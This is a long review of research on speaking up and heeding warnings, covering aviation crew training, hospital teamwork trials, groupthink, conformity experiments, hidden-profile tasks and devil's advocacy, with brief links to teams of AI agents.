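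Suppose captains make 100 dangerous errors (all numbers here are invented), and each causes a crash unless the first officer challenges it and the captain acts on the challenge. Before training, first officers challenge 50 errors and captains act on 40 of those challenges. That leaves 60 crashes, and 10 of the 60 crash recordings (17%) contain a challenge. After training, first officers challenge 90 errors and captains still act on 80% of the challenges, which prevents 72 crashes. Crashes fall to 28, but 18 of those 28 recordings (64%) contain a challenge that the captain did not act on.

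The training would have cut crashes by more than half, but someone with only the recordings would see failed warnings becoming more common and might conclude that it was useless. The same problem affects any archive that contains only failures, including the failed AI agent runs described earlier.

Like the NTSB's files, the transcripts also can't show whether someone who said nothing had missed a problem or had noticed it and not spoken up. Noort and colleagues compare their results with earlier research in which people raised about 44% of their safety concerns. But that figure is a share of all the concerns people had, and a transcript doesn't record the ones nobody mentioned.

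### How listeners respond

Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) studied near misses as well as accidents in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, to include flights on which a warning worked. The 45 incidents included 15 that killed someone, 15 that only damaged an aircraft and 15 that did neither. They found 172 occasions on which someone raised a safety concern in conversations between pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and sorted the responses into six types.

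| Response | What the listener does |
|---|---|
| Implementing | Does what the speaker asks |
| Declining | Considers the request and refuses it because it is mistaken or impossible |
| Questioning | Checks what the speaker said or meant |
| Elaborating | Adds information or works on the problem with the speaker |
| Dismissing | Rejects or ignores the concern without considering it |
| Token listening | Appears to respond without engaging with the concern |

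This is a better account of heeding than a scale that gives disagreement the lowest score, because people who speak up are sometimes wrong. Before a take-off in 1968, a warning horn sounded and the captain blamed the trim, a control setting. The first officer correctly replied that it could not be the trim. If he had simply agreed, the crew would have shared the captain's mistake. But the crew then made the worse mistake of continuing the take-off before finding the real cause, and the aircraft crashed.

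A crew can also voice a concern, receive a reassuring answer and still be wrong. In 2017 the crew of Air Canada Flight 759 lined up to land on an occupied taxiway that they took for the runway. They saw lights ahead and asked the controller to confirm that they could land. The controller replied, correctly, that nobody else was on the runway, and the crew accepted this, though neither side had explained the lights. A pilot waiting on the taxiway, who had a different view of the scene, corrected the error by saying over the radio, "He's on the taxiway!", and the controller then told Air Canada to go around.

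In *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) turned the six types into a coding method and tested it on 150 incidents. Coders agreed fairly well, scoring 0.73 to 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In her doctoral thesis, *Safety listening*, Pandolfo (2025) then applied the method to 412 incidents. After a team had lost track of what was happening, good listening helped it recover an accurate picture, and that recovery was associated with less severe outcomes.

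This is the closest that research on real flights has come to linking heeding with harm, but it compares incidents that differed in other ways. In the 45-incident study, the researchers drew all the harmless cases from radio recordings, while nearly all the fatal cases available to them were cockpit recordings. A controller who orders a pilot to stop is in a different position from a first officer who doubts a captain's judgment. If the larger study used a similar mix, some of the link between heeding and severity may reflect who was talking to whom. Some emergencies also leave a crew little chance to recover, however well they heed each other.

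### Controlled studies in hospitals

Rank causes similar problems in hospitals, where a nurse or junior doctor may see a senior doctor making a mistake. Hospitals also treat enough patients for researchers to measure deaths and injuries.

Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, studied 108 US veterans' hospitals, using records of 182,409 operations. Seventy-four had received training based on CRM and 34 had not yet. Each trained hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could attend together, and the trainers then coached the staff by telephone for a year. Staff learned to challenge one another about risks, and they had to use a checklist to guide briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards.

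Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others. But the trained hospitals started with a higher rate, 17 deaths per 1,000 operations compared with 15, and both groups ended at 14. An unusually high rate tends to move back towards the average even without training. The programme also set the order of training partly by how ready each hospital was, without randomising, so the hospitals trained early may have been more likely to improve anyway.

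The researchers tried to correct for this by comparing hospitals with similar starting death rates, size and complexity, and the death rate still fell about 50% more in the trained group. It also fell by 0.5 per 1,000 for each further quarter of training. *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) found that complications fell too. These results make an effect plausible, but matching hospitals can only correct for measured differences between them.

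A randomised trial avoids that weakness. Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Teamwork Training on Adverse Outcomes and Process of Care*, randomly assigned seven hospitals to CRM-based training for their labour wards and eight to carry on as usual. They trained 1,307 staff and analysed 28,536 deliveries. Their main measure was the share of deliveries with at least one listed bad outcome for mother or baby, ranging from death to a severe tear. This share fell from 9.0% to 8.3% in the trained hospitals and from 9.4% to 7.2% in the untrained ones, so the training had no detectable benefit.

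The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, however. Deliveries in one hospital tend to resemble one another because the same staff handle them, so each extra delivery adds less information than a delivery somewhere else would. Researchers allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ICC

Here n is the number of deliveries per hospital, and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike deliveries in the same hospital are. With the 1,000 deliveries per hospital that the researchers assumed in planning and the ICC of 0.015 that they measured, the design effect is about 16, so 1,000 deliveries give about as much information as 63 independent ones. The final result was compatible with trained hospitals doing anywhere from 3.2 percentage points better than the others to 5.6 points worse. Severe tears and admissions of babies to intensive care also outnumbered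 all the other outcomes combined, and better communication may do little to prevent tears.

One of the trial's 11 measures of speed improved. Trained teams took an average of 21.2 minutes from the decision to perform an immediate caesarean to the first cut, compared with 33.3 minutes for untrained teams. This could be a real gain in coordination, but if the training had no effect and the 11 measures were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one would cross the usual threshold for statistical significance.

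Two further studies of surgical training show why a comparison group and a long follow-up matter. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial by Duclos and colleagues in which deaths fell significantly both in hospitals that received team training and in those that did not, with no significant difference between the two groups. The training would have looked successful without the comparison group. A study by Forse and colleagues had no comparison group, and found that deaths fell from 2.7% to 1% within nine months of the training but had risen to 1.5% a year later.

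A more recent review, *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments* (2026), found consistent improvements in learning and behaviour, but none of the studies it covered directly measured deaths or complications.

### Which parts work by themselves?

There is some evidence on training people to challenge a superior, all of it from simulations. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) taught anaesthesiologists the two-challenge rule, which was borrowed from aviation. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* reports that the anaesthesiologists spoke up more afterwards, but that the researchers had hoped for more because the participants knew they would get chances to practise. The review also covers a randomised experiment by Raemer and colleagues, in which a 50-minute workshop had no significant effect. In the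 experiment, 35 practising anaesthesiologists attended the workshop before a simulated operation and another 36 attended it afterwards.

*Challenging authority during an emergency* (Friedman, Perelman and McLuckie, 2017) compared two groups of anaesthesia residents, who are doctors still in specialist training. One group learned how to challenge a supervisor's decision, and the other received only general teamwork training. The first group did better in a simulated emergency. This suggests that general CRM training is not enough and that a course has to explicitly teach people how to challenge a superior. Raemer's participants were already practising specialists, and a single short workshop may do less to change their settled habits.

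Speaking up is also associated with better team performance in simulations. ECRI's *Speak-Up Techniques Result in Improved Outcomes in Simulated Anesthesia Induction* (2012) describes a study of 31 pairs of nurses and residents in which the pairs that spoke up more performed better technically. The direction of cause is unclear, because more skilled pairs may notice more problems worth mentioning.

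The evidence is mixed on whether a leader's behaviour gets juniors to speak up. In *Power and conflict* (2015), Friedman, Hayter and Everett had a senior anaesthetist make wrong decisions in front of residents, following either a hierarchical or an inclusive script. Residents were not significantly more likely to speak up when the script was inclusive. Noort and colleagues cite other simulations in which juniors spoke up more often or sooner when a leader encouraged them or used inclusive language. A pleasant manner may matter less than an explicit request, such as a captain telling a first officer to repeat any warning the captain ignores.

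Briefings are the only practice with evidence on deaths. In the veterans' hospitals, the death rate fell by 0.6 per 1,000 operations for each step up a four-point scale of how widely a hospital used briefings and debriefings. The hospitals reported their own use, so the figure is rough. Staff gave examples of briefings in which they discovered that a patient was taking blood thinners, or that the operating room lacked a piece of equipment. Nobody had to contradict a surgeon to mention these things. Briefings may therefore save lives mainly by helping a team notice problems early, while everyone is still expected to raise them.

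The evidence is weakest for measures that work even when the captain does not listen, such as letting a first officer call a go-around or take the controls. None of these studies isolated the effect of either measure.

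## What has research on groupthink and conformity established?

Experiments have shown that people often go along with a unanimous majority that is plainly wrong, but conform much less when one other person disagrees with the majority. They have also shown that groups tend to miss facts that only one member knows. There is fair evidence that a leader who states a preference early narrows the discussion. The evidence for groupthink, the best-known theory in this field, is much weaker.

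### Janis's model and the Bay of Pigs

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term "groupthink" in a 1971 magazine article of the same name. He used it for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so badly that they stop judging their options realistically. His main case was the Bay of Pigs, where the United States landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles in April 1961 to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days.

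President Kennedy's advisers accepted that a surprise raid by obsolete bombers would destroy Castro's air force, that his army was too weak to dislodge a small brigade, and that he could not put down an uprising. All three assumptions were wrong, and, according to Janis, none of the advisers questioned the CIA's planners about them.

Some people did have doubts about the plan. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, objected strongly in a memorandum but by his own account raised only "a few timid questions" in meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to push the matter further. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, did not pass on strong objections from three officials outside the group. Senator William Fulbright spoke against the plan at the president's invitation, and the president then moved to the next item without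 asking for reactions. At the most important meeting, the president asked the members one by one for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger. At least five people had therefore noticed something wrong, but the group either did not hear their objections in full or did not heed them.

Janis built a causal model from this and other fiascos, including the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War. The table shows his later, fuller version of the model, as summarized in *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993). Each stage is supposed to produce the next.

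| Stage | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Antecedents | A cohesive group, which is necessary but not sufficient; isolation from outsiders; no tradition of impartial leadership; no methodical procedures; members with similar backgrounds and beliefs; an outside threat with little hope of a better solution than the leader's; low self-esteem after failures, difficulties or moral dilemmas |
| Symptoms | An illusion of invulnerability; explaining away warnings; belief in the group's own morality; stereotypes of opponents; pressure on dissenters; self-censorship; an illusion of unanimity; "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group |
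| Defective decisions | Too few alternatives and objectives considered; no second look at the preferred option or the rejected ones; a poor search for information; bias in using it; no plans for setbacks |

Janis later insisted that investigators diagnose groupthink only when they find practically all of the symptoms, along with the antecedents and the defects in the decision. His model is therefore a strong claim that researchers can test, whereas in everyday use "groupthink" often just means too much agreement.

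### His remedies

Janis recommended nine precautions:

1. The leader asks every member to act as a critic and accepts criticism of his own judgment.
2. Senior people who give a group a task don't say at the start which answer they prefer.
3. Several outside groups work on the same question under different leaders.
4. Members discuss the question with trusted colleagues in their own departments and report the reactions.
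5. Outside experts attend meetings and challenge the core members.
6. At least one member plays devil's advocate whenever the group weighs alternatives.
7. If a rival is involved, the group spends a long session on warning signs and on different accounts of the rival's intentions.
8. The group sometimes splits into subgroups under different chairmen, which then meet to settle their differences.
9. After reaching a provisional agreement, the group holds a "second-chance" meeting where members voice their remaining doubts.

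Janis drew many of his remedies for groupthink from the working methods of two groups he considered successful: the planners of the Marshall Plan, the American aid program to rebuild post-war Europe, and Kennedy's advisers in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Most of the missile-crisis advisers had also worked on the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, which rules out a difference in talent, so Janis credited the better result to changes in procedure. But the two crises posed different problems, the advisers had a recent humiliation to learn from, and a single success can't show which of several changes mattered. Janis also acknowledged that his remedies had drawbacks, such as long debates when a crisis needs a quick answer, hurt feelings, and leaks from outside groups.

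### Testing the model on historical cases

Janis had read the histories of these decisions already knowing how they turned out. Philip Tetlock tried a more systematic method in 1979, analysing public statements by leaders in several of Janis's cases. Aldag and Fuller report that leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simplistically and referred to the United States and its allies more favourably. They were not significantly more negative about their opponents, although the theory predicted they would be. Public statements are a weak guide to private deliberation, though, because a leader may simplify an issue to win support.

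*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) calls a 1992 test by Tetlock and four colleagues the most comprehensive and rigorous of the historical studies. The researchers used a standard set of statements to record how historians had described the group behind each of ten decisions, then compared each description with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision making. The results matched Janis's classification of his original seven cases, five as groupthink and two as careful.

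Hindsight may have biased the historians' descriptions. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know a group failed tend to infer that it worked badly. But hindsight can't explain everything, because Tetlock's team found that the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran, which failed disastrously, did not fit the groupthink pattern.

Tetlock's team also tested the links in Janis's chain. Structural and procedural faults, including biased leadership, were strongly linked to the pursuit of agreement, which was strongly linked to the symptoms of groupthink and, through them, to defective decisions. Cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to the pursuit of agreement. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) reached a similar result, and the key antecedents it identified included a lack of impartial leadership and methodical procedures. It built on an earlier study of 19 Cold War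 crises, which found that groups that handled information badly got worse outcomes.

Clark McCauley also reanalyzed Janis's cases, in 1989, to see whether the advisers had really been persuaded. Esser reports that McCauley found advisers who agreed publicly without being privately convinced in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, but not in the other four cases of groupthink he examined. Janis had mainly described people who came to believe what the group believed. The difference matters because a leader who asks for objections can draw out doubts that advisers have kept to themselves, but may hear none from advisers who have talked themselves out of their doubts.

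### What a leader's early opinion does

Laboratory experiments let researchers choose how the leader behaves. Matie Flowers (1977) asked teams of students to solve a crisis involving a school's staff and trained their leaders in one of two styles. Closed leaders pressed for their own solution and for unanimity, while open leaders encouraged discussion. Teams with open leaders suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. Carrie Leana (1985) found much the same with a business problem. Teams with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions, and they tended to go along when the leader stated a preference early. *Testing the groupthink model* reports an experiment in which groups whose leaders promoted their own solution also discussed fewer facts and reached a decision faster.

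Esser reports that students in Leana's study accepted a directive leader's solution but expressed less private agreement with it. McCauley saw a similar pattern in the Bay of Pigs decision. If the pattern is general, a leader should not treat everyone's assent as independent support for the plan.

Among the antecedents in Janis's model, directive leadership has the most consistent support, but Aldag and Fuller point out that part of this result is true almost by definition. If a leader promotes one solution and discourages others, the group will naturally discuss fewer solutions. The effect on the facts discussed is more informative, since a leader could promote a solution and still hear all the evidence.

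The experiments also provide more evidence about discussions than about decisions. Of the five laboratory studies of leadership that Esser reviews, three did not measure the quality of the final decision, and he lists no effect of leadership on quality for the other two. One of those two found that groups whose leaders promoted a solution considered more alternatives, although their members dissented less. A narrower discussion is likely to do harm when the leader is wrong, but may only save time otherwise.

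A captain or chairman can easily act on this finding by asking for other people's views before giving his own. The lead agent in the car-plant example did the reverse when it put the 2019 closure date into every instruction. Experiments on language models are needed to determine whether they defer to such a statement as students do.

### What did not hold up

Janis thought that cohesion was the central cause of groupthink, but laboratory evidence gives this little support. Flowers compared groups of friends with groups of strangers and found no effect of cohesion. Leana found that members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what the model predicts. A 1994 meta-analysis of nine experiments, which Esser describes, found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. It did suggest that cohesion might do harm in large groups whose members are drawn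 together by liking each other rather than by commitment to the task.

Janis had already noted the evidence behind Leana's result, writing in his article that people who feel accepted by a group are less afraid of punishment for speaking out. He argued that cohesion instead makes members unwilling to think critically in the first place. That may be true, but it fits poorly with a model that lists self-censorship as a symptom of groupthink, and it is harder to test.

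Defenders of the theory can fairly object that the experiments barely resembled Janis's cases. A few students who share a class are a poor substitute for a president's inner circle facing a war, and telling strangers that they are compatible may not make them feel like a group. One experiment did find that groups under threat made worse decisions when they were also cohesive. Aldag and Fuller agree that student groups are a poor test. But experiments this weak neither support nor refute the theory. Historical studies of real governments under pressure did not find that cohesion predicted groupthink either.

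Research has also given little support to the idea that the symptoms form a single syndrome. Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables of the groupthink model*, measured all 24 variables in 64 groups of four people and confirmed only two of 23 predictions. Aldag (2022), in a later article also called *Groupthink*, adds that seven of the other results were significant in the opposite direction. With 23 tests at the usual threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so two confirmations are weak support, and seven reversals are hard to attribute to chance.

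*The organizational application of groupthink and its limitations in organizations* studied working teams that faced crises. The symptoms of groupthink fell into two clusters. One was associated with better performance, and the other had no significant relationship with it. Confidence and a sense of common purpose may help a team carry out a plan, even if they make the team less likely to question it.

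Researchers can also find symptoms of groupthink in almost any failure. One study of the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which a space shuttle broke apart after launch, searched the official report for statements that were evidence for or against groupthink, and found twice as many for it. The researchers acknowledged that they had no comparison group. Aldag and Fuller note that the signs of groupthink increased in the last day before launch, which might only show people settling on a decision, as any group must.

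Janis's remedies could work even if his explanation is wrong. The experiments on leadership give some support for keeping the leader impartial, and the historical studies give some support for methodical procedures. The other remedies need their own tests. Of these, researchers have tested the devil's advocate most.

### One ally against a unanimous majority

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity. In each one, a group of young men looked at a line and said aloud which of three other lines matched it in length. All but one of them were working for Asch. The real participant answered near the end, and on 12 of the 18 rounds he first heard everyone before him give the same wrong answer. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 participants went along with the wrong answer on 36.8% of those 12 rounds. About a quarter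 of them never did.

Asch then had one other person in the group give the correct answer every time. Participants gave the majority's answer only about a quarter as often. In another version, the dissenter chose a line even further from the correct length than the majority's choice, and errors still fell to 9%. An ally therefore helps partly by being right and partly by showing that disagreement is possible. But when the ally switched to the majority's answers halfway through, most of the conformity returned.

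Some of those who gave in told Asch they had decided the majority must be right, while others had known the right answer but did not want to stand out. McCauley found these two kinds of agreement in government. In Kennedy's cabinet room, Schlesinger might have been an ally to anyone else with doubts, so passing over him in the vote may have kept others from objecting too.

Asch's situation was unusual because the answer was obvious and nobody could discuss it, and his majority also had no leader. *When leaders are in the numerical majority or minority* describes experiments in which people read about a team choosing between solutions. They rated a solution more favourably when both the leader and the majority backed it than when only one did, so a subordinate who disagrees with both probably has a harder task than Asch's participants did.

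### Facts that only one person knows

Asch's participants could all see the lines, but in most real groups people know different things. A hidden profile is a decision task in which the facts that everyone shares favour a wrong option, and members can identify the right option only by pooling the facts that each holds alone. Suppose a flight with a sick passenger must land at one of two airports, Ashby or Brill. The captain, the first officer and the airline's dispatcher on the ground must agree on which one, and each fact they know about the airports counts equally.

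| Fact | Who knows it | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby is nearer | All three | Ashby |
| Ashby has a longer runway | All three | Ashby |
| Brill has a hospital beside the airport | Captain | Brill |
| The fog at Brill has cleared | First officer | Brill |
| Brill has a spare aircraft for the other passengers | Dispatcher | Brill |

Suppose a captain and two other crew members are choosing between two airports, Ashby and Brill. Each person knows the same two facts in favour of Ashby and a different fact in favour of Brill, so all three prefer Ashby. Together they have three facts for Brill and two for Ashby. If the captain says "Ashby looks best to me", the other two can honestly agree, and the crew will choose the worse airport without anyone having held back an objection.

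Everyone will prefer Brill only after the group has shared all three facts that support that choice. If the dispatcher mentions the spare aircraft, the captain and first officer see a tie at two facts each, while the dispatcher still prefers Ashby. If the first officer then mentions the fog, only the captain knows all three facts, and the other two see a tie.

Shared facts also have more chances to come up. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 50% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others. A fact that all three people know then has an 87.5% chance of coming up, compared with 50% for a fact that only one knows. The chance that all three facts for Brill come up is only 12.5%.

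Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first hidden profile experiment in 1985, with groups of four. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83% of the groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were split among members to form a hidden profile. Each group had the same information in total, so the difference came from how it was distributed.

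Later experiments have repeated the result many times. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) pooled 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups decided better when they brought up more of the facts that only one member knew, and this mattered more than the share of the discussion they spent on those facts.

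This problem differs from fear of a leader, and teaching subordinates to be assertive would only partly solve it. The first officer in the example agrees with the captain and has no reason to challenge him, so he needs some other reason to mention the fog. The worker agent that left out the photograph of the last car was in a similar position. Researchers have since also given hidden profiles to teams of language models.

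### When disagreement improves the decision

Stasser and Titus found that 12% of the groups they had set up to disagree at the start found the best option, compared with 24% of those set up to agree. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that an argument would bring out more facts. But they had tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, and a later reanalysis found that at most 15 of 57 groups began with the intended mix of preferences.

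Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people their preferences first and then using the answers to form groups. Students played members of an airline's selection committee choosing one of four candidates for a long-haul pilot job. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each member's information sheet listed only three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for each of the others. Most people therefore preferred a worse candidate before the discussion.

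| Group of three before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagree, and all are wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagree, and one is right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member has all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody began with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed compared preferences and made its choice without mentioning any facts. The longer discussions also covered more of the facts about candidate C, which statistically accounted for the better decisions. Members who had to defend different wrong candidates apparently ended up discussing the right one as well.

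The benefit of disagreement among members who were all wrong is the less certain of the two main results. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and nearly three-quarters of those groups still chose badly. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that groups with a lone dissenter succeeded only 5% of the time. They suggest the pilot task was easier, because the best candidate stood out more clearly once enough facts were known.

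When only one member was right, the group still chose correctly 62% of the time. This is striking beside Asch's results because that member was also alone and could not prove the answer from their own facts. Unlike Asch's participants, however, these members could give reasons, and the experimenters had told everyone that members held different information and that one candidate was clearly the best. The groups also had no leader and had to reach a unanimous decision. The researchers could not randomly assign who preferred C, so some of the advantage may have come from those members being better at judging the evidence.

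People may not use the facts that a discussion brings out. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, argue that a group has to both discuss and weigh information thoroughly and without bias. For example, someone who already prefers Ashby may hear that the fog at Brill has cleared and decide that this hardly matters.

The disagreement in the pilot experiment was authentic dissent, meaning that the people who argued for a candidate really preferred that candidate. A chairman whose advisers all agree can't get authentic dissent by asking for it, though he can appoint someone to argue the other side.

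## Does appointing a devil's advocate improve decisions?

In experiments, groups with a devil's advocate usually make better plans than groups that talk until they agree. But an assigned critic helps less than a colleague who really disagrees, and people who hear an assigned critic may put their effort into defending their initial view. A group can also have everyone act as a critic for a few minutes by imagining that the plan has failed.

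### Two procedures, one decision

Suppose a coffee company can roast 1,000 tonnes a year and sold 900 last year. Sales grew by 15%, and the managing director wants to build a second plant. If that growth continues, the company will need 1,035 tonnes next year, more than it can produce.

With devil's advocacy, the managers who favour the plan write it down along with its assumptions, and a colleague attacks it without having to suggest anything better. She might point out that two-thirds of last year's growth came from one supermarket contract, and that without another like it, sales would grow by 5% a year and the existing plant would be big enough for two more years. The managers might then decide to delay building until a second large customer signs. The advocate attacks the revised plan, and they repeat this until both sides can accept it.

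Dialectical inquiry requires more of critics, who must reverse the plan's assumptions and build a rival plan on the reversed ones. For example, they might assume that growth is about to stop and propose paying another company to roast the extra coffee in busy months. The two sides debate, agree on which assumptions they believe, and write a final plan based on those. Richard Cosier, a management researcher, calls the need for a rival plan the fundamental difference between the methods. He suggests that a group might get the benefit of examining its assumptions without writing a rival plan.

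### The evidence in favour

In an influential 1986 study, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared groups that analysed a business case using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus, in which members discuss a question until they can all support an answer. Judges rated the groups' assumptions and plans. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, summarise the earlier research as showing that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry make better strategic decisions than consensus groups.

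To find the reason, they also compared each group's work with the average quality of what its members produced alone. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. If this is right, a consensus group can discuss a problem and still produce a plan no better than a typical member would have written alone.

Other experiments tested individuals who only read or watched the argument. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, people studied a company's problem and proposed strategies for it. Some received only an expert's analysis and proposal, which is how staff often present a plan to executives. Others received a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical inquiry, on paper or on videotape. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled studies of devil's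 advocacy and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) review of team conflict, that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not.

Both lines of research therefore compare having an assigned critic with having none. A chairman whose advisers all agree faces that choice, so the results are useful to him, but they can't show how a devil's advocate compares with an adviser who has real doubts.

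Researchers have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from five decades. Case and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) compared the two in 25 groups. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions but took longer. It also produced worse recommendations in groups whose members tended to think about problems in simpler terms, and those members took part less equally.

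Fjermestad points out that managers led the process in the case and field studies, whereas the experiments left leadership out. Advocates in the laboratory criticise other students' plans, so these experiments can't show how much of the benefit would remain in a company, where an advocate may have to criticise the plan of a managing director who can refuse them a promotion.

### What it costs the group

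Two experiments disagree on whether structured conflict makes a group less pleasant to work in. In the 1986 experiment, members of the groups that used it were less satisfied than members of consensus groups. Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the design with a business simulation game instead of the written case. Their participants, 16 groups of students and 8 groups of managers, were more satisfied with either form of conflict than with consensus, and seemed to find the debates exhilarating. People may enjoy an argument more when playing a game over several rounds than when analysing a single case.

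The groups using dialectical inquiry also spent more on factories and research. Chanin and Simko take this spending as a sign of better long-term planning, and prefer it to judges' ratings because the game records it directly. But spending more is not necessarily a better decision, since the coffee company's advocate helped by persuading it to spend less, or at least later.

### The same words from a sincere dissenter

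Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an appointed devil's advocate could replace real disagreement. In two experiments published in 2001, she and her colleagues kept the dissenter's arguments the same and changed only what the others knew about why the dissenter was making them. She describes both experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

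In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Everyone started below $150,000. The researchers had written all the messages that seemed to come from the other participants. Each participant read that two of the others also wanted a low award. The third either agreed with them, sincerely favoured a high award, or argued for a high award because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

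Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position. Nemeth concludes that they were convincing themselves they had been right.

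For this last result, she reports a comparison with people who faced a sincere dissenter. A devil's advocate left people more one-sided than real dissent did, but the comparison does not show that the group would have been better off with no critic at all. The researchers also measured people's thoughts, and a personal injury award has no correct answer to check them against.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, went on to test whether the advocate's real beliefs matter. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again by computer. One member of each group was an accomplice who typed from a script. Some groups took her for a sincere dissenter. Others knew she was playing devil's advocate and were told either that she privately agreed with them, that she believed her arguments, or nothing about her own view. Participants then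 listed as many solutions to the problem as they could.

People who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had faced the devil's advocate. The benefit disappeared when someone had asked the dissenter to argue her position, even if everyone knew she believed it. Nemeth suggests that playing a role takes no courage, and that people engage less with someone playing a role because they cannot hope to change her position.

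These experiments isolate the effect of sincerity very well because the devil's advocate and the sincere dissenter follow the same script. For the same reason, they cannot measure the value of an advocate's search for new information, which is much of what makes a devil's advocate useful. The coffee company's advocate helped by going through the sales figures and finding the supermarket contract, which nobody else had mentioned. Producing more and better solutions also does not ensure a good decision, since the group still has to choose one.

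### Which facts a group looks for

A group that has settled on an option tends to look for information that supports it. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, tested whether dissent prevents this one-sided search. Their participants were 201 employees and managers rather than students. The researchers asked which option each person preferred, then formed groups of three in which either everyone agreed or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy.

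Real disagreement prevented one-sided searches for information better than devil's advocacy did, partly because it made groups less sure of their choice, and less confident groups searched in a more balanced way. A devil's advocate may have trouble producing that doubt, because the others know that nobody in the group actually disagrees.

Members of these groups could answer one another, and those who disagreed could raise whatever points had led them to their view, whereas Nemeth's dissenters followed a script. The experiment therefore compares real and assigned dissent as they would occur in a company, but it can't separate the effect of sincerity from the effect of better arguments.

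In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied how groups put more and more into a losing course of action. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over a series of decisions. Escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate. Perhaps the formal role gives a group with real doubts a reason to keep discussing them instead of outvoting the dissenter and moving on.

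### How the findings fit together

| Comparison | Measure | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with a devil's advocate and consensus groups (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) | Judges' ratings of assumptions and plans | Devil's advocate |
| People who did and did not hear a devil's advocate (Schwenk, 1990) | Quality of judgments | Devil's advocate |
| A sincere dissenter and an advocate using the same words (Nemeth and colleagues) | Number and quality of solutions | Sincere dissenter |
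| Groups that really disagreed and groups that used devil's advocacy (*Productive conflict in group decision making*) | Balance of the search for information | Real disagreement |

Most of these results are compatible. An assigned critic is better than none, and a real one is better still. They are harder to reconcile if hearing an advocate makes people more committed to their original view, because groups with advocates should then make worse plans. Differences in procedure may explain the conflict. In business devil's advocacy, the plan's supporters have to answer the objections and rewrite the plan, so an objection can improve the plan even if they resent the criticism. Nemeth's participants only had to read the advocate's messages and could dismiss them. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

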